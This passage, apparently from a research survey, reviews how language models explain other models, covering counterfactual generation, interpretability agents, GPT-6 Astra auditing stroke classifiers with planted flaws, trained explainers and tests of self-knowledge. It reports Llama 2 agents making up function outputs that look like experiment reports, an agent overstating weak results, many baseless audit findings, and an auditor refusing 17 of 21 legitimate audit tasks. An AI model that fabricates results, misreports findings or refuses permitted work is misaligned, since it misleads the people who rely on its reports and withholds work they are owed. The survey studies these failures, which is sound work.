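Here φ turns a text into a list of numbers, and s is the cosine similarity between two such lists. The language model is used only to train φ. ChatGPT writes good counterfactuals and deliberately bad ones that change the wrong concept, and φ learns to place a review close to the good ones and away from the bad ones. Matching is up to 1,000 times faster than generating a text. For the lobster review, a match might be a review that praises the pizza, service and cosy atmosphere of another restaurant.

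The researchers tested both methods on CEBaB, a set of restaurant reviews for which people wrote counterfactuals. Three of the five target sentiment classifiers were small fine-tuned language models, and two were versions of Llama 2. The table shows the average distance between each method's estimate and the estimate from the human-written counterfactual, so lower is better.

| Where the counterfactual comes from | One per review | Average of ten |
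|---|---|---|
| T5 trained on human rewrites | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT, three examples in the prompt | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| ChatGPT, no examples | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Matching with the trained φ | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Random review with the right concept value | 0.66 | 0.54 |

Generated texts were clearly better than matches. The pool seems to have been the weak point of matching, because the matching error dropped to 0.09 when the researchers added the human rewrites to the pool.

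However, the ranking reversed on a later benchmark from partly the same group. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, wrote explicit equations for how concepts influence each other and had GPT-4o turn the resulting values into texts, such as job applicants' personal statements. To make a reference counterfactual, they changed one concept, used the equations to update everything downstream of it, and had GPT-4o write the text again with the same outline and fictional author. Measured against these references, generated counterfactuals had an error of 0.55, while the best matching method had an error of 0.34. The best matching method also ordered the effects of two changes correctly 74% of the time, compared with 49% for generated counterfactuals, which is about the same as guessing.

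Toker and colleagues suggest that language models did well on CEBaB because they are good at imitating how a person edits a short review, and CEBaB's standard was human edits. On their own benchmark, a good counterfactual has to reflect how the concepts influence each other. This seems right, but the new references favour matching for a similar reason, since the candidates come from the same equations and GPT-4o prompts as the references. The winning matching method represents texts with a model trained to predict the same label as the target, but a method of that kind had done no better on CEBaB than picking a review at random. Because the results on the two benchmarks differ so much, they give little basis for choosing a method for a third kind of text.

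The result also limits when a theorem in the earlier paper applies. Gat and colleagues prove that explanations based on approximate counterfactuals always put the effects of two changes in the right order. The proof assumes that the target's average output is the same on the approximate texts as on the true counterfactuals. This assumption fails when a language model edits only the words about the concept and ignores what else would have changed.

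The difference f(x̃) − f(x) is exact because it comes from running the target classifier on both texts. But it is "the effect of service" only if the rewrite changed nothing else, and the language model may also have made the decor sound better. Software can partly check for this. Gat and colleagues trained small classifiers to detect each concept, and used them to discard rewrites that had changed something else before training φ.

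### Agents that choose their own experiments

In both of those jobs, a person decides what to ask about the target. An agent is a language model that makes this decision itself. It picks inputs, reads the outputs, forms a hypothesis and picks more inputs to test it.

*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) is an early test of such agents, built from more than 2,000 functions with known definitions. In one problem, the function returned a high value for words related to road transport. An agent based on GPT-4 tried "cat", "tree" and "car", found that only "car" scored highly, then tried "airplane", "bus" and "boat", and concluded that the function responds to ground vehicles. The GPT-4 agent performed best but failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. It tended to miss local details, such as a small range of inputs on which a function behaved differently. Agents based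 on Llama 2 often made up a function's outputs instead of running it, so their explanations were simulated but looked like reports of experiments.

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to vision models. In its system, MAIA, a language model that can read images also has tools to create and edit them, so it can test what a single unit of a vision model responds to. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses a MAIA agent to label visual concepts and requires it to reach a conclusion after 25 rounds of experiments.

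### An audit of 32 stroke models

FIND and MAIA date from when language models were much weaker, and most of FIND's functions were artificial. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) tested a recent model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, on classifiers trained on data from real patients in the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 people in 36 countries. The classifiers use 25 facts recorded at the start, such as age, blood pressure and level of consciousness. Some predict death within six months, and others predict death or dependency at six months.

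Liu and Yang trained four kinds of classifier for each of the two outcomes: a logistic regression, a neural network, gradient-boosted trees and an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate curve for each input plus a few interactions. This gave eight clean models. They then made three copies of each and planted one flaw in every copy by adding a function δ to its log-odds:

f′(x) = f(x) + δ(x).

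In one copy, δ lowered the log-odds by 1.0 for a subgroup, such as women with a certain visual defect, which is enough to turn a predicted risk of 50% into 27%. In another, δ reversed the effect of an established risk factor, so that drowsiness, for example, made death look less likely. In the third, δ created a sudden jump of 1.0, up or down, at some age, blood pressure or delay before treatment. The eight clean models and their altered copies made 32 models to audit.

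GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times, in 96 separate sessions. Its only tool ran Python code that could send invented patients to the model and get log-odds back. GPT-6 Astra had no access to the model's weights, the training data or the internet. In the prompt, Liu and Yang gave the kind of model, the outcome and the inputs, and asked for an explanation of what the model computes and lists of its problems and unexpected relationships. They defined the three kinds of problem to look for but didn't mention that flaws had been planted. A typical session took 16 minutes and 12 tool calls. Liu and Yang fixed the rules for judging before the first session and used a program to apply them. They also logged all 1,219 tool calls and found no attempt to look inside a model.

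The explanation was a surrogate model, a formula with terms for single inputs, inputs above some threshold, and pairs of inputs. On held-out later patients, the surrogates had a mean R² of 0.976 with the audited models' log-odds, compared with 0.959 for a surrogate that an analyst fitted with standard statistical methods. The neural networks were the hardest to reproduce, at 0.941, and the logistic regressions the easiest, at 0.995.

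GPT-6 Astra's surrogates were also longer, with a median of 128 terms against the analyst's 42. Extra terms usually improve the fit, and Liu and Yang did not compare surrogates of equal length, so the higher R² may be weak evidence of who is better at describing a model. They acknowledge that a clinician could not take in a formula that long at a glance. Such a formula is better suited to a program that checks the model than to a patient or doctor who wants a reason for a decision.

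GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of the 72 sessions on flawed models. All three misses were on one model, a logistic regression in which Liu and Yang had reversed the effect of a visuospatial disorder, the smallest of the planted reversals. Astra either found the flaw in all three sessions on a model or missed it in all three, so the effective sample size is 24 models, and the 95% interval for the detection rate is 80% to 99%. In 68 of the 69 successful sessions, Astra listed the planted flaw first.

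A script that Liu and Yang wrote for the task found all 24 flaws. The comparison isn't quite fair to the language model, because they knew what kinds of flaw to expect and gave the script a list of established risk factors. GPT-6 Astra had to design its own search and supply the medical knowledge. But its prompt named the same three kinds of flaw, so the experiment doesn't show how well it would find other kinds, where a language model would have the most to offer over a script.

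### Why 60% of the reports failed and only 15% were baseless

The 96 sessions produced 1,132 reports of problems, of which a program could check 1,089 against the audited model. Liu and Yang had expected at most 10% of these to fail the check they set in advance, but 655 (60%) failed. They re-examined the failures and found that most described something the model really did. Only 164 reports (15% of the 1,089) described something the program could not find in the model.

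The gap comes from how the check works. For a reported step, the program computes the model's average log-odds at values of that input just below and just above the reported cut point. The report passes if the average jumps by at least 0.25 in the stated direction. If GPT-6 Astra correctly reported a jump of 0.12 at a blood pressure of 150, the report would fail because the jump is too small to count as a problem. There were 412 such failures, in which the average effect was at least half the reported size but below 0.25. Another 79 reports failed because they were true for at least 5% of the patients but not on average.

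| Kind of problem | Checkable reports | Passed | Present but too small | True for some patients | Not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 921 | 378 | 409 | 50 | 84 (9%) |
| Wrong direction | 113 | 22 | 0 | 29 | 62 (55%) |
| Subgroup | 55 | 34 | 3 | 0 | 18 (33%) |
| All | 1,089 | 434 | 412 | 79 | 164 (15%) |

The 60% is therefore the share of reports that did not describe a problem of the preset size and scope, and the 15% is the share that had no visible basis in the model. The 60% is the relevant figure for someone who has to sort through the list, while the 15% is closer to a measure of how often the language model's reports about the target were false. The 15% is rougher because Liu and Yang chose the categories after seeing the results, and because some of the 164 reports may be true of a rare kind of patient that GPT-6 Astra had invented for a query.

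The average also hides a large difference between kinds of report. Only 9% of the reported steps were not found, compared with 55% of the checkable claims that a risk factor worked in the wrong direction. At least 21 of the 22 such claims that passed were the planted reversals, so at most one of the other 92 passed. A step is close to a raw measurement because it is a difference between outputs at neighbouring values. A claim about direction generalises from the patients the language model happened to try, and adds a judgement about which direction is medically expected.

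The audits were worst on clean models. GPT-6 Astra listed at least one problem in 21 of the 24 sessions on them, with an average of 17 per session, against 10 on flawed models. Many of these problems came from boosted trees and explainable boosting machines, whose predictions move in small steps by design. In 11 of the 21 sessions, the program could not find the first listed problem in the model. The first item was very reliable when a model had a serious flaw but unreliable otherwise, and a hospital that commissions an audit doesn't know whether its model has one. Liu and Yang recommend having a program check every report against the model before a person reads it, which adds little work because the checks need only more queries.

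### Reading weights or running code

*Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026), an earlier study by the same researchers, suggests that for small networks, an agent that only queries a model is at no disadvantage compared with one that can read its weights. Liu and Yang trained neural networks to predict death after a brain haemorrhage in simulated patients. Most of the networks contained a planted relationship, such as a risk that rises only when two laboratory values are both high. The laboratory values were unnamed, so medical knowledge could not help.

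GPT-6 Astra worked under three conditions: with the weights in its prompt and no tools, with a tool for running code with the weights loaded, or with the same tool but only the network's predictions. Without tools, it recovered the planted relationship in all 12 sessions on networks with 353 weights. On networks with 3,457 weights and the standard instruction, it recovered a planted threshold in all three sessions but a planted interaction in only one of three. It wrote that it could not do the calculations it had planned, and instead described how the network behaved around one average patient.

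With the tool, it succeeded in all 39 sessions, on networks of up to 38,401 weights, and raised no false alarms in 21 sessions on networks with nothing planted. In 12 of those 39 sessions it had only predictions, and the results closely matched the others. Access to weights also made little difference in the stroke study. When Liu and Yang loaded the weights of the two clean neural networks into the tool, the surrogates' mean R² was 0.951, compared with 0.947 from queries alone.

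They also trained a network on records that left out many deaths among women farmers over 65, so that it underestimated the risk for this group. With the tool, GPT-6 Astra identified the group in all six sessions, three with the weights and three without. A scripted search found the group in under a second but put the age limit at 70. They also gave the language model 21 tasks that involved auditing or repairing this network, or auditing an unbiased counterpart. With no tools and a one-sentence instruction to answer the request, it declined 17 of them, mostly on the grounds that the question had no unique answer. With a longer instruction that told it to choose a defensible interpretation and continue, it declined none. An auditor's refusal can therefore result from its prompt, in which case it isn't evidence about the network being audited.

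In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 named the planted flaw in 16 of 18 small networks for planning radiotherapy, using only the weights and with all tools disabled. This fits the results without tools on the smallest networks, where a language model can do the arithmetic in its written reasoning.

None of this refutes Casper and colleagues' case for white-box access. These networks have about 20 inputs and behave smoothly, so a few thousand well-chosen queries cover them fairly well, but no number of queries can cover a language model. One response is to train explainers on the target model's internal states.

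### Where measurement ends

The most reliable part of any of these explanations is the record of what the target returned for each input, provided the queries took place. The Llama 2 agents in FIND show why that record should come from the tool and not from the language model's account of what it did.

The description of the results is less reliable, because a language model can misread its own data. In one of FIND's numeric problems, the function dropped from about 9.7 to 0.7 around x = 5.7. GPT-4 queried every whole number from −50 to 50 and got 8.05 at 5, 3.81 at 6 and 1.23 at 7, but reported that the drop was between −6 and 0. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes a more recent case, in which an agent studied how a language model identifies who receives something in a sentence. The agent concluded that its experiment "strongly supports" its account of the mechanism, although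 the mechanism's measured performance was −4.2%. Running the stated rule as a program and comparing its output with the target's catches errors like GPT-4's. The R² of a surrogate is one such check. Being able to check explanations this way is a reason to prefer them in a form that a program can run.

An agent's correct description may also come partly from memory rather than from its experiments. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.1 ran experiments on the parts of small language models and explained what each part does. For one well-known mechanism in GPT-2, Claude could list the parts and their roles before running any experiments, because it had learned the published findings in training. The researchers then replaced some of the experimental results with shuffled ones. The explanations stayed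 about as accurate until the results were more than 70% noise, and then became much worse. The evidence therefore mattered, but the accuracy at moderate levels of noise could reflect either memory or skill at reading noisy data. Shuffling the evidence is a similar test to replacing the target, and would be useful for any agent whose subject appears in its training data. The International Stroke Trial is public and much studied, so GPT-6 Astra may have had some idea of what a stroke model would contain.

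Claims about the world need the most checking. GPT-6 Astra also listed relationships in the clean stroke models that medical knowledge would not predict, 601 of them after Liu and Yang merged duplicates. When they tested each one on patients who joined the trial later, only 11% held, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of inputs. A conventional statistical scan of the training data listed 101 relationships, of which 28% held. The language model could have read the classifiers correctly and still produced this result. In the earlier study, it had listed three to eight "unexpected" relationships even for networks with nothing planted in them. These were real, correctly measured features of the networks, but the networks had learned them from noise. As Oh and Jin argue, explaining a model faithfully is not enough to explain what it models. When Liu and Yang dropped every relationship that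 the training data did not support before this test, the share that held rose to 33% for the language model and 30% for the scan. If each relationship is counted once per outcome, 19 of the language model's passed both tests, and the scan had already found 16 of them.

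## Training a language model to explain a target model

GPT-6 Astra had to query every stroke model from scratch because its training included nothing about those models. Researchers can also train a language model on data from one target, so that its weights hold information about that target before anyone asks for an explanation. What the explainer can truthfully report then depends on the information it received about the target.

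An early attempt, *RecExplainer* (Lei, Lian and colleagues, 2023), trained a language model to imitate a recommender system. *CAuSE* (Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) started each explanation from a classifier's internal state. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used the results of experiments on a language model as the answers to train on.

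| Study | Target | What training takes from the target | What the explainer sees of the case | Source of the reasons used in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues | Recommender | Recommendations, rankings, embeddings | Purchases, embeddings or both | None |
| Bandyopadhyay and colleagues | Image-and-text classifier | Predictions, hidden states, effects of interventions | Hidden state | People and GPT-4o |
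| Li and colleagues | Language model | Results of measurements | Text, an internal vector or both | The measurements |

### Imitating a recommender

The recommender in *RecExplainer* is SASRec, a small transformer. It turns the list of items a person has bought into a vector of about 200 numbers, called the user embedding, and also has a vector for every item. The closer an item's vector is to the user embedding, the higher the item's score. The explainer is Vicuna-7B, an open language model from 2023 that is now far out of date.

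In behaviour alignment, Vicuna receives the titles of a person's purchases and learns to predict what SASRec would recommend next, how it would rank five items and whether it would score an item high or low. The correct answers come from SASRec, not from what the person went on to buy. Intention alignment uses the same tasks but replaces the titles with SASRec's embeddings, which a small network converts to the format of Vicuna's word embeddings. Vicuna also learns to list a person's purchases from SASRec's embedding of that person. Hybrid alignment uses both titles and embeddings.

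Lei and colleagues then asked each version whether a user would like an item, and why. GPT-4 rated the answers from 0 (a wrong verdict) to 3 (a right verdict with a satisfying explanation). These are the results for video games.

| Explainer | Agrees with SASRec on likes and dislikes | SASRec's top choice among its five guesses | Rating of explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, not aligned | 50.3% | 0.3% | 2.07 |
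| Behaviour alignment | 83.7% | 74.6% | 2.32 |
| Intention alignment | 93.9% | 84.4% | 1.67 |
| Hybrid alignment | 91.9% | 80.6% | 2.52 |

The version that worked from embeddings alone predicted SASRec best but got the worst ratings. It could recover only 12% of a user's purchases from the embedding, and its explanations cited products the user had never bought. Those explanations were false, but the low ratings are partly unfair. SASRec's score depends on the purchases only through the user embedding, so details missing from the embedding could not have affected the score.

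The ratings are a poor guide to faithfulness. Wrong verdicts get zero, so an explainer that is right half the time should average at most 1.5, yet the unaligned Vicuna averaged 2.07. Some of this gap may arise because its accuracy was measured on a separate task with a different prompt. Lei and colleagues also describe its explanations as ambiguous and mostly rated 2, so hedged explanations probably avoided a zero even when they were wrong.

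None of the training tasks includes a reason for a recommendation. SASRec supplies the verdicts, but Vicuna has to produce the reasons from what it has learned about games and shoppers. When SASRec did not recommend the Xbox 360 game *Far Cry 2* to one user, the hybrid version explained that the user preferred accessories to games and had bought nothing for that console. This may be right, but SASRec receives only item numbers, not words like "Xbox 360". It could still have learned from purchase histories which items belong to the same console. Deleting the accessories from the history and running SASRec again would test the claim, but Lei and colleagues report no such test.

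They also asked the hybrid version to explain one recommendation in terms of consoles and then in terms of genres, and it gave a suitable explanation each time. They count this as an advantage because users can choose the kind of explanation they want. However, the user's request doesn't change what SASRec relied on to make the recommendation.

Lei and colleagues also tested the explanations against SASRec's output by training a small language model to predict SASRec's score from an explanation's text. On video games, the mean squared error was 1.28 for the hybrid version's explanations and 3.70 for the unaligned Vicuna's. But the hybrid version's printed explanations begin with "Yes" or "No", which reveals much of the score before any reason appears.

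So none of the three alignments makes the text an explanation of the recommender. Behaviour alignment makes the verdict depend on SASRec, and embeddings strengthen that dependence. If Lei and colleagues replaced SASRec and repeated the training, the verdicts would change, but the reasons might change only enough to fit the new verdicts. Unlike LIME's coefficients, which show how its surrogate model makes predictions, Vicuna's stated reasons need not reflect even how Vicuna makes its own.

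### Starting from a classifier's hidden state

The classifiers in *CAuSE* take an image and a text as input. Some detect whether a meme is offensive, some check whether a picture supports a statement, and others answer questions about pictures. Each has an encoder that compresses the input into a hidden state, the vector c, and a small network C₁ that computes the class from c.

The explainer is GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. A small network converts c into the format of a word embedding and puts it in place of GPT-2's first token, and GPT-2 writes the explanation from there. During training, a second classifier, C₂, with the same architecture as C₁, receives a compressed version of GPT-2's output and has to arrive at the same class. The training objective adds four terms:

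L = L_φ + L_TS + L_IIT + R_match.

- L_φ is GPT-2's error in predicting each next word of a reference explanation. People wrote the references for two of the datasets, and GPT-4o drafted those for the memes.
- L_TS is the difference between the class probabilities from C₁ and C₂.
- L_IIT is the same difference after an intervention. The researchers run both networks on one input and record a random fifth of the neurons. They then run both on another input while holding those neurons at the recorded values.
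- R_match is the distance between the weights of C₁ and C₂.

The idea is that if C₂ can replace C₁ even under intervention, GPT-2's output must preserve what the classifier uses. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues prove a version of this under idealised assumptions. But the proof concerns the vector that C₂ receives, which comes from the scores GPT-2 gives to every word in its vocabulary, added up over the whole text. A reader sees only the words GPT-2 picks, and these could form an unrelated explanation even if the scores carry all the necessary information.

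The reference explanations also describe the picture, not the classifier. A person who writes that a room is a bathroom because it has a toilet has not examined what the classifier responded to. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues use these explanations only where the classifier was right. Where the classifier was wrong, the explainer learns only to match its prediction, so it gets no examples of reasons for mistakes, even though mistakes are often what people want explained.

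The table compares CAuSE with two vision-language models, LLaVA and PaLiGemma, which were either prompted or fine-tuned to imitate the classifier. Each F1 score, out of 100, measures how well the explainer's stated class agrees with the classifier's prediction. The ranges for CAuSE cover four classifiers.

| Explainer | Memes | Statements about pictures | Questions about pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
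| Prompted vision-language models | 45.5–58.4 | 31.2–38.8 | 35.1–91.1 |
| Fine-tuned vision-language models | 72.3–72.4 | 64.3–64.9 | 94.1 |
| GPT-2 with the hidden state, L_φ only | 68.6–99.5 | 93.3–98.8 | 59.8–97.4 |
| CAuSE, all four terms | 70.6–99.4 | 94.1–98.9 | 61.2–87.8 |

Bandyopadhyay and colleagues write that the vision-language models did worse on all metrics. But on questions about pictures, the fine-tuned models agreed with the classifier more often than CAuSE did for any of its four targets. The comparison is approximate because the published table doesn't name the classifier the vision-language models were imitating.

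The scores cover only the stated class. CAuSE has an advantage here because it receives the vector from which C₁ computes the class, while a vision-language model has to infer the prediction from the image and text. GPT-2 does nearly as well with the hidden state and L_φ alone, so most of the agreement comes from the hidden state, not the causal terms. Those terms helped more in a harder test, which also scores only the class. It alters the hidden state until the classifier changes its prediction, then checks whether the explainer states the new class. The full objective did best in 10 of 12 combinations of classifier and dataset.

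One test did compare the reasons with a measurement on the target, using LIME attributions for VisualBERT, one of the classifiers. A multimodal language model ranked explanations by how well they matched the attributions, with two points for first place and none for last. CAuSE averaged 1.08, 1.15 and 1.01 on the three datasets, and the version with L_φ alone averaged 0.98, 0.96 and 0.87. The gain is small and relies on another language model's rankings, but it is the best evidence in the study that the training affects the reasons.

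In one example, a classifier answered "yes" to the question "Is a storm going on?" and CAuSE explained the answer as "yes because it is black and white". Bandyopadhyay and colleagues suggest that the classifier was using a shortcut, treating a colourless picture as stormy. A good explainer should find such shortcuts, but the explanation could also be a poor sentence from a small language model. They could have tested this by running the classifier on a colour version of the picture, but they don't report doing so.

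### Training on the results of experiments

The first two studies had no correct reasons to train on. Li and colleagues get round this by asking only questions that an experiment can answer. Let M be the target, q a question about it and T(M, q) the answer that an interpretability procedure gives. Training minimises

L = −E_q[log p(T(M, q) | q)],

where p is the probability the explainer gives to that answer. The explainer thus learns to produce the measured answer directly from the question. There are three tasks.

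1. Feature descriptions. A feature here is a direction in the target's internal states, not a column of a table. A feature might be active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", and the right description would be "city names". The explainer receives the direction as a vector in place of a word. Its training answers are published descriptions that other software wrote by looking at the texts on which each feature is active.
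2. Activation patching. The target reads "Paris is the capital of", but the researchers replace some of its internal states with states from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer has to predict whether the answer changes, and to what.
3. Input ablation. The target answers a multiple-choice question that comes with a hint, such as "The answer is B". The explainer has to predict whether the target would change its answer without the hint, and to what.

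Input ablation comes closest to explaining a decision, because it tests whether part of the input made a difference. When Qwen3-8B was trained to explain its own answers, it got both parts of these questions right 83.4% of the time, up from 8.9% before training. The untrained model predicted that a hint mattered in only 8.6% of cases, although about half the answers changed.

### Can a model explain itself better than another model can?

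Li and colleagues asked whether a model has privileged access to its own workings, meaning an advantage from drawing on its own internal states. They hypothesized that a model trained to explain its own computations does so more accurately than a different model trained to explain those same computations. To test this, they trained several explainers on the same data about one target, Llama-3.1-8B.

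The table gives scores out of 100 for feature descriptions. For held-out features, another language model judged how close each description was to the published one. The other two score columns use a harder test on kinds of vector absent from training. These scores measure how well a simulator can use a vector's description to predict where the vector is active. The last column shows how similar the explainer's internal states are to the target's on the same text.

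| Explainer | Held-out features | Whole internal states | Differences between states | Similarity to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target itself) | 76.2 | 49.7 | 32.0 | – |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 | 32.4 | 96.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 | 29.9 | 85.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 | 12.3 | 0.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random projection | 63.9 | 12.6 | 12.2 | – |
| Llama-3.1-70B, pre-trained projection | 74.1 | 33.8 | 20.6 | 21.5% |
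| Nearest feature in the training data | 58.5 | 38.9 | 18.5 | – |

Llama-3.1-8B explained itself better than Qwen3-8B or the much larger Llama-3.1-70B explained it. On whole internal states, both other models did worse than copying the description of the most similar training feature. But Llama-3-8B, an earlier model with the same architecture and similar training, scored within a point of Llama-3.1-8B on every measure, which suggests that the advantage doesn't come from being the same model.

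The two 70B rows suggest that much of the advantage that looked like self-knowledge may be a matter of format, because a model can more easily interpret vectors that resemble its own. Llama-3.1-70B has longer internal vectors than the target, so a projection has to convert one format into the other. If the projection starts out random, the explainer has to learn the conversion along with everything else. Training the projection beforehand to match the two models' internal states raised the score on held-out features from 63.9 to 74.1 and nearly tripled the score on whole states.

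The speed of learning supports the same conclusion. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama-3.1-8B reached 71% of its final score on held-out features, while Qwen3-8B reached 35% of its own. Qwen presumably spent much of its training learning to read Llama's vectors. Li and colleagues don't report the control that would test this, which is Qwen with a pre-trained projection.

When the target was another model, Gemma-2-9B, its instruction-tuned version explained its features better than Gemma-2-9B itself did, with scores of 57.1 and 43.5. Llama-3.1-8B scored 34.5. Li and colleagues attribute the instruction-tuned version's higher score to abilities it gained from instruction tuning. On this task, their evidence supports a claim weaker than the hypothesis, namely that models from the target's own family explain it better than other models do.

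A difference in format can't fully explain the results for input ablation, where the explainer receives only text. The table shows how often each explainer got the complete answer right.

| Target | Explained by Llama-3.1-8B | Explained by Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.8% | 56.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.1% | 83.4% |

Each model explained itself best, though Qwen's advantage was about 25 points and Llama's only 7. This is probably because a model can simulate itself. To predict what it would answer without the hint, Qwen can ignore the hint and answer the question, and it will tend to make its usual mistakes, whereas Llama has to learn those mistakes from examples. A fine-tuned copy of the target also mostly avoids the usual objection to simulators, that they may depend on different things from the target. A close relative of the target might avoid it too, but Li and colleagues tested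 none on this task.

Activation patching gives similar results. Qwen predicted its own outcomes correctly 64.0% of the time, compared with 54.1% for Llama. A version of Qwen that never received the internal vector still reached 59.9%. So most of Qwen's accuracy, and more than half of its lead over Llama, didn't require reading that vector.

That version is the kind of control that other researchers now consider essential. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) studied methods in which one language model describes another's internal states. On six sets of factual questions, a Llama model that read those states averaged 64% correct, and so did one that read only the original text. In a further experiment, the describing model often filled in facts that it had learned and the target had not. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh,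 Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) similarly found that simple classifiers given only the input words did as well as a language model at predicting labels derived from the model's own hidden states. Singh and colleagues accept that a model simulating itself has privileged access, but they don't count this as introspection in the strong sense, which would require the model to represent its own states as such.

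### Later tests of privileged access

The evidence since then is mixed. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites a study in which models predicted their own sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random their output is, no better than they predicted other models'. But *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that others could predict a model better with its own explanations than with explanations by outside models.

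The most direct challenge, *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), uses the same pair of 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3-8B and an instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues collected odd behaviour from real conversations and had an AI agent edit the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a short function that produces random numbers. It gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 runs when the function's parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were "a" and "b".

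The researchers turned such experiments into yes-or-no questions about whether an edit would change the behaviour. They trained Qwen and Llama on 23,944 questions about themselves and on the same number about each other. Neither model predicted itself better than the other model did. Claude Opus 4.8, which had no such training and saw only the conversation, did about as well as the trained models or slightly better.

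Karvonen and colleagues aren't sure why their result differs. Privileged access may be fragile, or it may need more data to show on such varied behaviour. The results may also differ because a model can work out the one-letter answer to a hint question before it replies, but can't as easily simulate 30 long responses to an edited prompt before answering "yes" or "no".

In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) offer the best evidence that self-explanation draws on more than the training answers. They trained Qwen3-8B to explain its own answers to hint questions, with a penalty for changing those answers. Its behaviour still changed slightly, so some of the training answers no longer matched it. In those cases, Qwen's explanations fitted the new behaviour 79% of the time. The figure was 82% for moral judgements of Reddit posts and 63% for refusals of requests.

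Qwen's explanations fitted its own behaviour best even when all the training answers came from Llama, although their accuracy fell from 88% to 69%. A model that had only memorised its training answers would not do this. Guo and colleagues also found that when a change to Qwen's internal states shifted its answer, its explanation usually shifted in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89. Without the penalty, however, Qwen's behaviour drifted further and its explanations described the old model better than the new one.

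### What a trained explainer inherits

A trained explainer predicts the result of an experiment on the target model without running it. Its answers are model-grounded in the sense that different experimental results in training would have produced different answers. But those results describe the target as it was when they were collected. If the target changes, LIME's next explanation reflects the change, whereas a separately trained explainer that receives only text keeps describing the old target until someone retrains it. CAuSE is in between, since it reads the target's current hidden state but learned to interpret hidden states from an earlier version of the target.

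The explainer can also learn the errors of the method that supplied its training answers. Li and colleagues examined 100 feature descriptions that their automatic judge had scored zero. They blamed about 28 on the explainer and about 43 on poor training labels. Another 18 described features that were active too rarely to describe well, and the judge was wrong about the other 11. One feature was active on phrases like "rather than", but its published label was "technical terms and phrases related to computational or algorithmic processes". The explainer correctly described it as marking comparisons and contrasts.

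In that case the explainer was more accurate than its training labels. This can happen when the errors are scattered, because a model trained on thousands of labels can learn the general pattern and ignore the occasional mistake. But if the labelling software always missed a certain kind of feature, or if removing a hint also changed the format of the question, the explainer would learn the resulting error. Testing it against more labels from the same method would not reveal the problem.

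For a question as specific as whether one hint mattered, removing the hint and running the target again is usually better than asking a trained explainer. The experiment takes one more run and gives the actual answer, whereas Qwen's predictions about itself were wrong about one time in six. Li and colleagues also recommend checking such explanations against more rigorous methods when the stakes are high. A trained explainer would be more valuable if it could name a cause that nobody had thought to test.

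Karvonen and colleagues tried to train models for this, using the conclusions their agent wrote after its investigations as the target answers. After training, a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model was 68% accurate at saying whether a planted hint had influenced it, up from 59%, but Qwen3-8B didn't improve. When explaining other behaviour, the trained models often made specific predictions about what would change the outcome, and many were wrong.

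## Testing whether an explanation helps predict the model

Karvonen and colleagues could show that many of their trained models' explanations were wrong because the explanations implied predictions they could check by running the target. In a more general test based on the same idea, a simulator reads an explanation and predicts what the target will do on other inputs. The explanation scores well if it makes those predictions more accurate.

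Unlike in a simulated explanation, the explanation here already exists, and we use the simulator's predictions to test it. We also have to run the target to compare the predictions with its real outputs. In the studies below, the targets are language models, and most of the explanations are ones the targets wrote about their own answers.

### Counterfactual simulatability

Simulatability is how well an explanation lets a simulator predict the target model's outputs. Predicting the output that the explanation is about may be trivial, because explanations often state the answer. Counterfactual simulatability instead tests the simulator's predictions on related inputs. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to measure it for explanations in ordinary prose.

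In one example, GPT-4 answered "yes" when asked whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. It explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would then expect another "yes" to the question of whether pork belly is hard to find there, but GPT-4 answered "no". The explanation was factually correct but gave readers a false idea of how GPT-4 answers such questions.

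Chen and colleagues give each explanation two scores. Let C be the set of related questions to which the explanation implies an answer. For a question x′ in C, let h(x′) be the answer a reader infers and f(x′) the target's actual answer. Then

precision = (number of questions in C where h(x′) = f(x′)) / |C|.

Generality is one minus the average similarity between the questions in C. An explanation about what Muslims eat applies to a narrower range of questions than one about what all humans eat, so it has lower generality.

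On yes-or-no questions that require several facts, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4, compared with about 50% for guessing. To check the method, the researchers made the models defend the answer they had not chosen, and precision fell from 83% to 38%. The correlation between precision and people's ratings of how plausible each explanation was came to only about 0.01, which supports Jacovi and Goldberg's argument that people can't judge faithfulness by reading an explanation.

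A precision of 80% may still owe little to the explanation, because a reader might have predicted 80% of the answers without it.

### Normalised simulatability gain

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) deal with this by having each simulator predict twice, once without the explanation and once with it. If A₀ is the accuracy without the explanation and A₁ the accuracy with it, the normalised simulatability gain is

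NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀).

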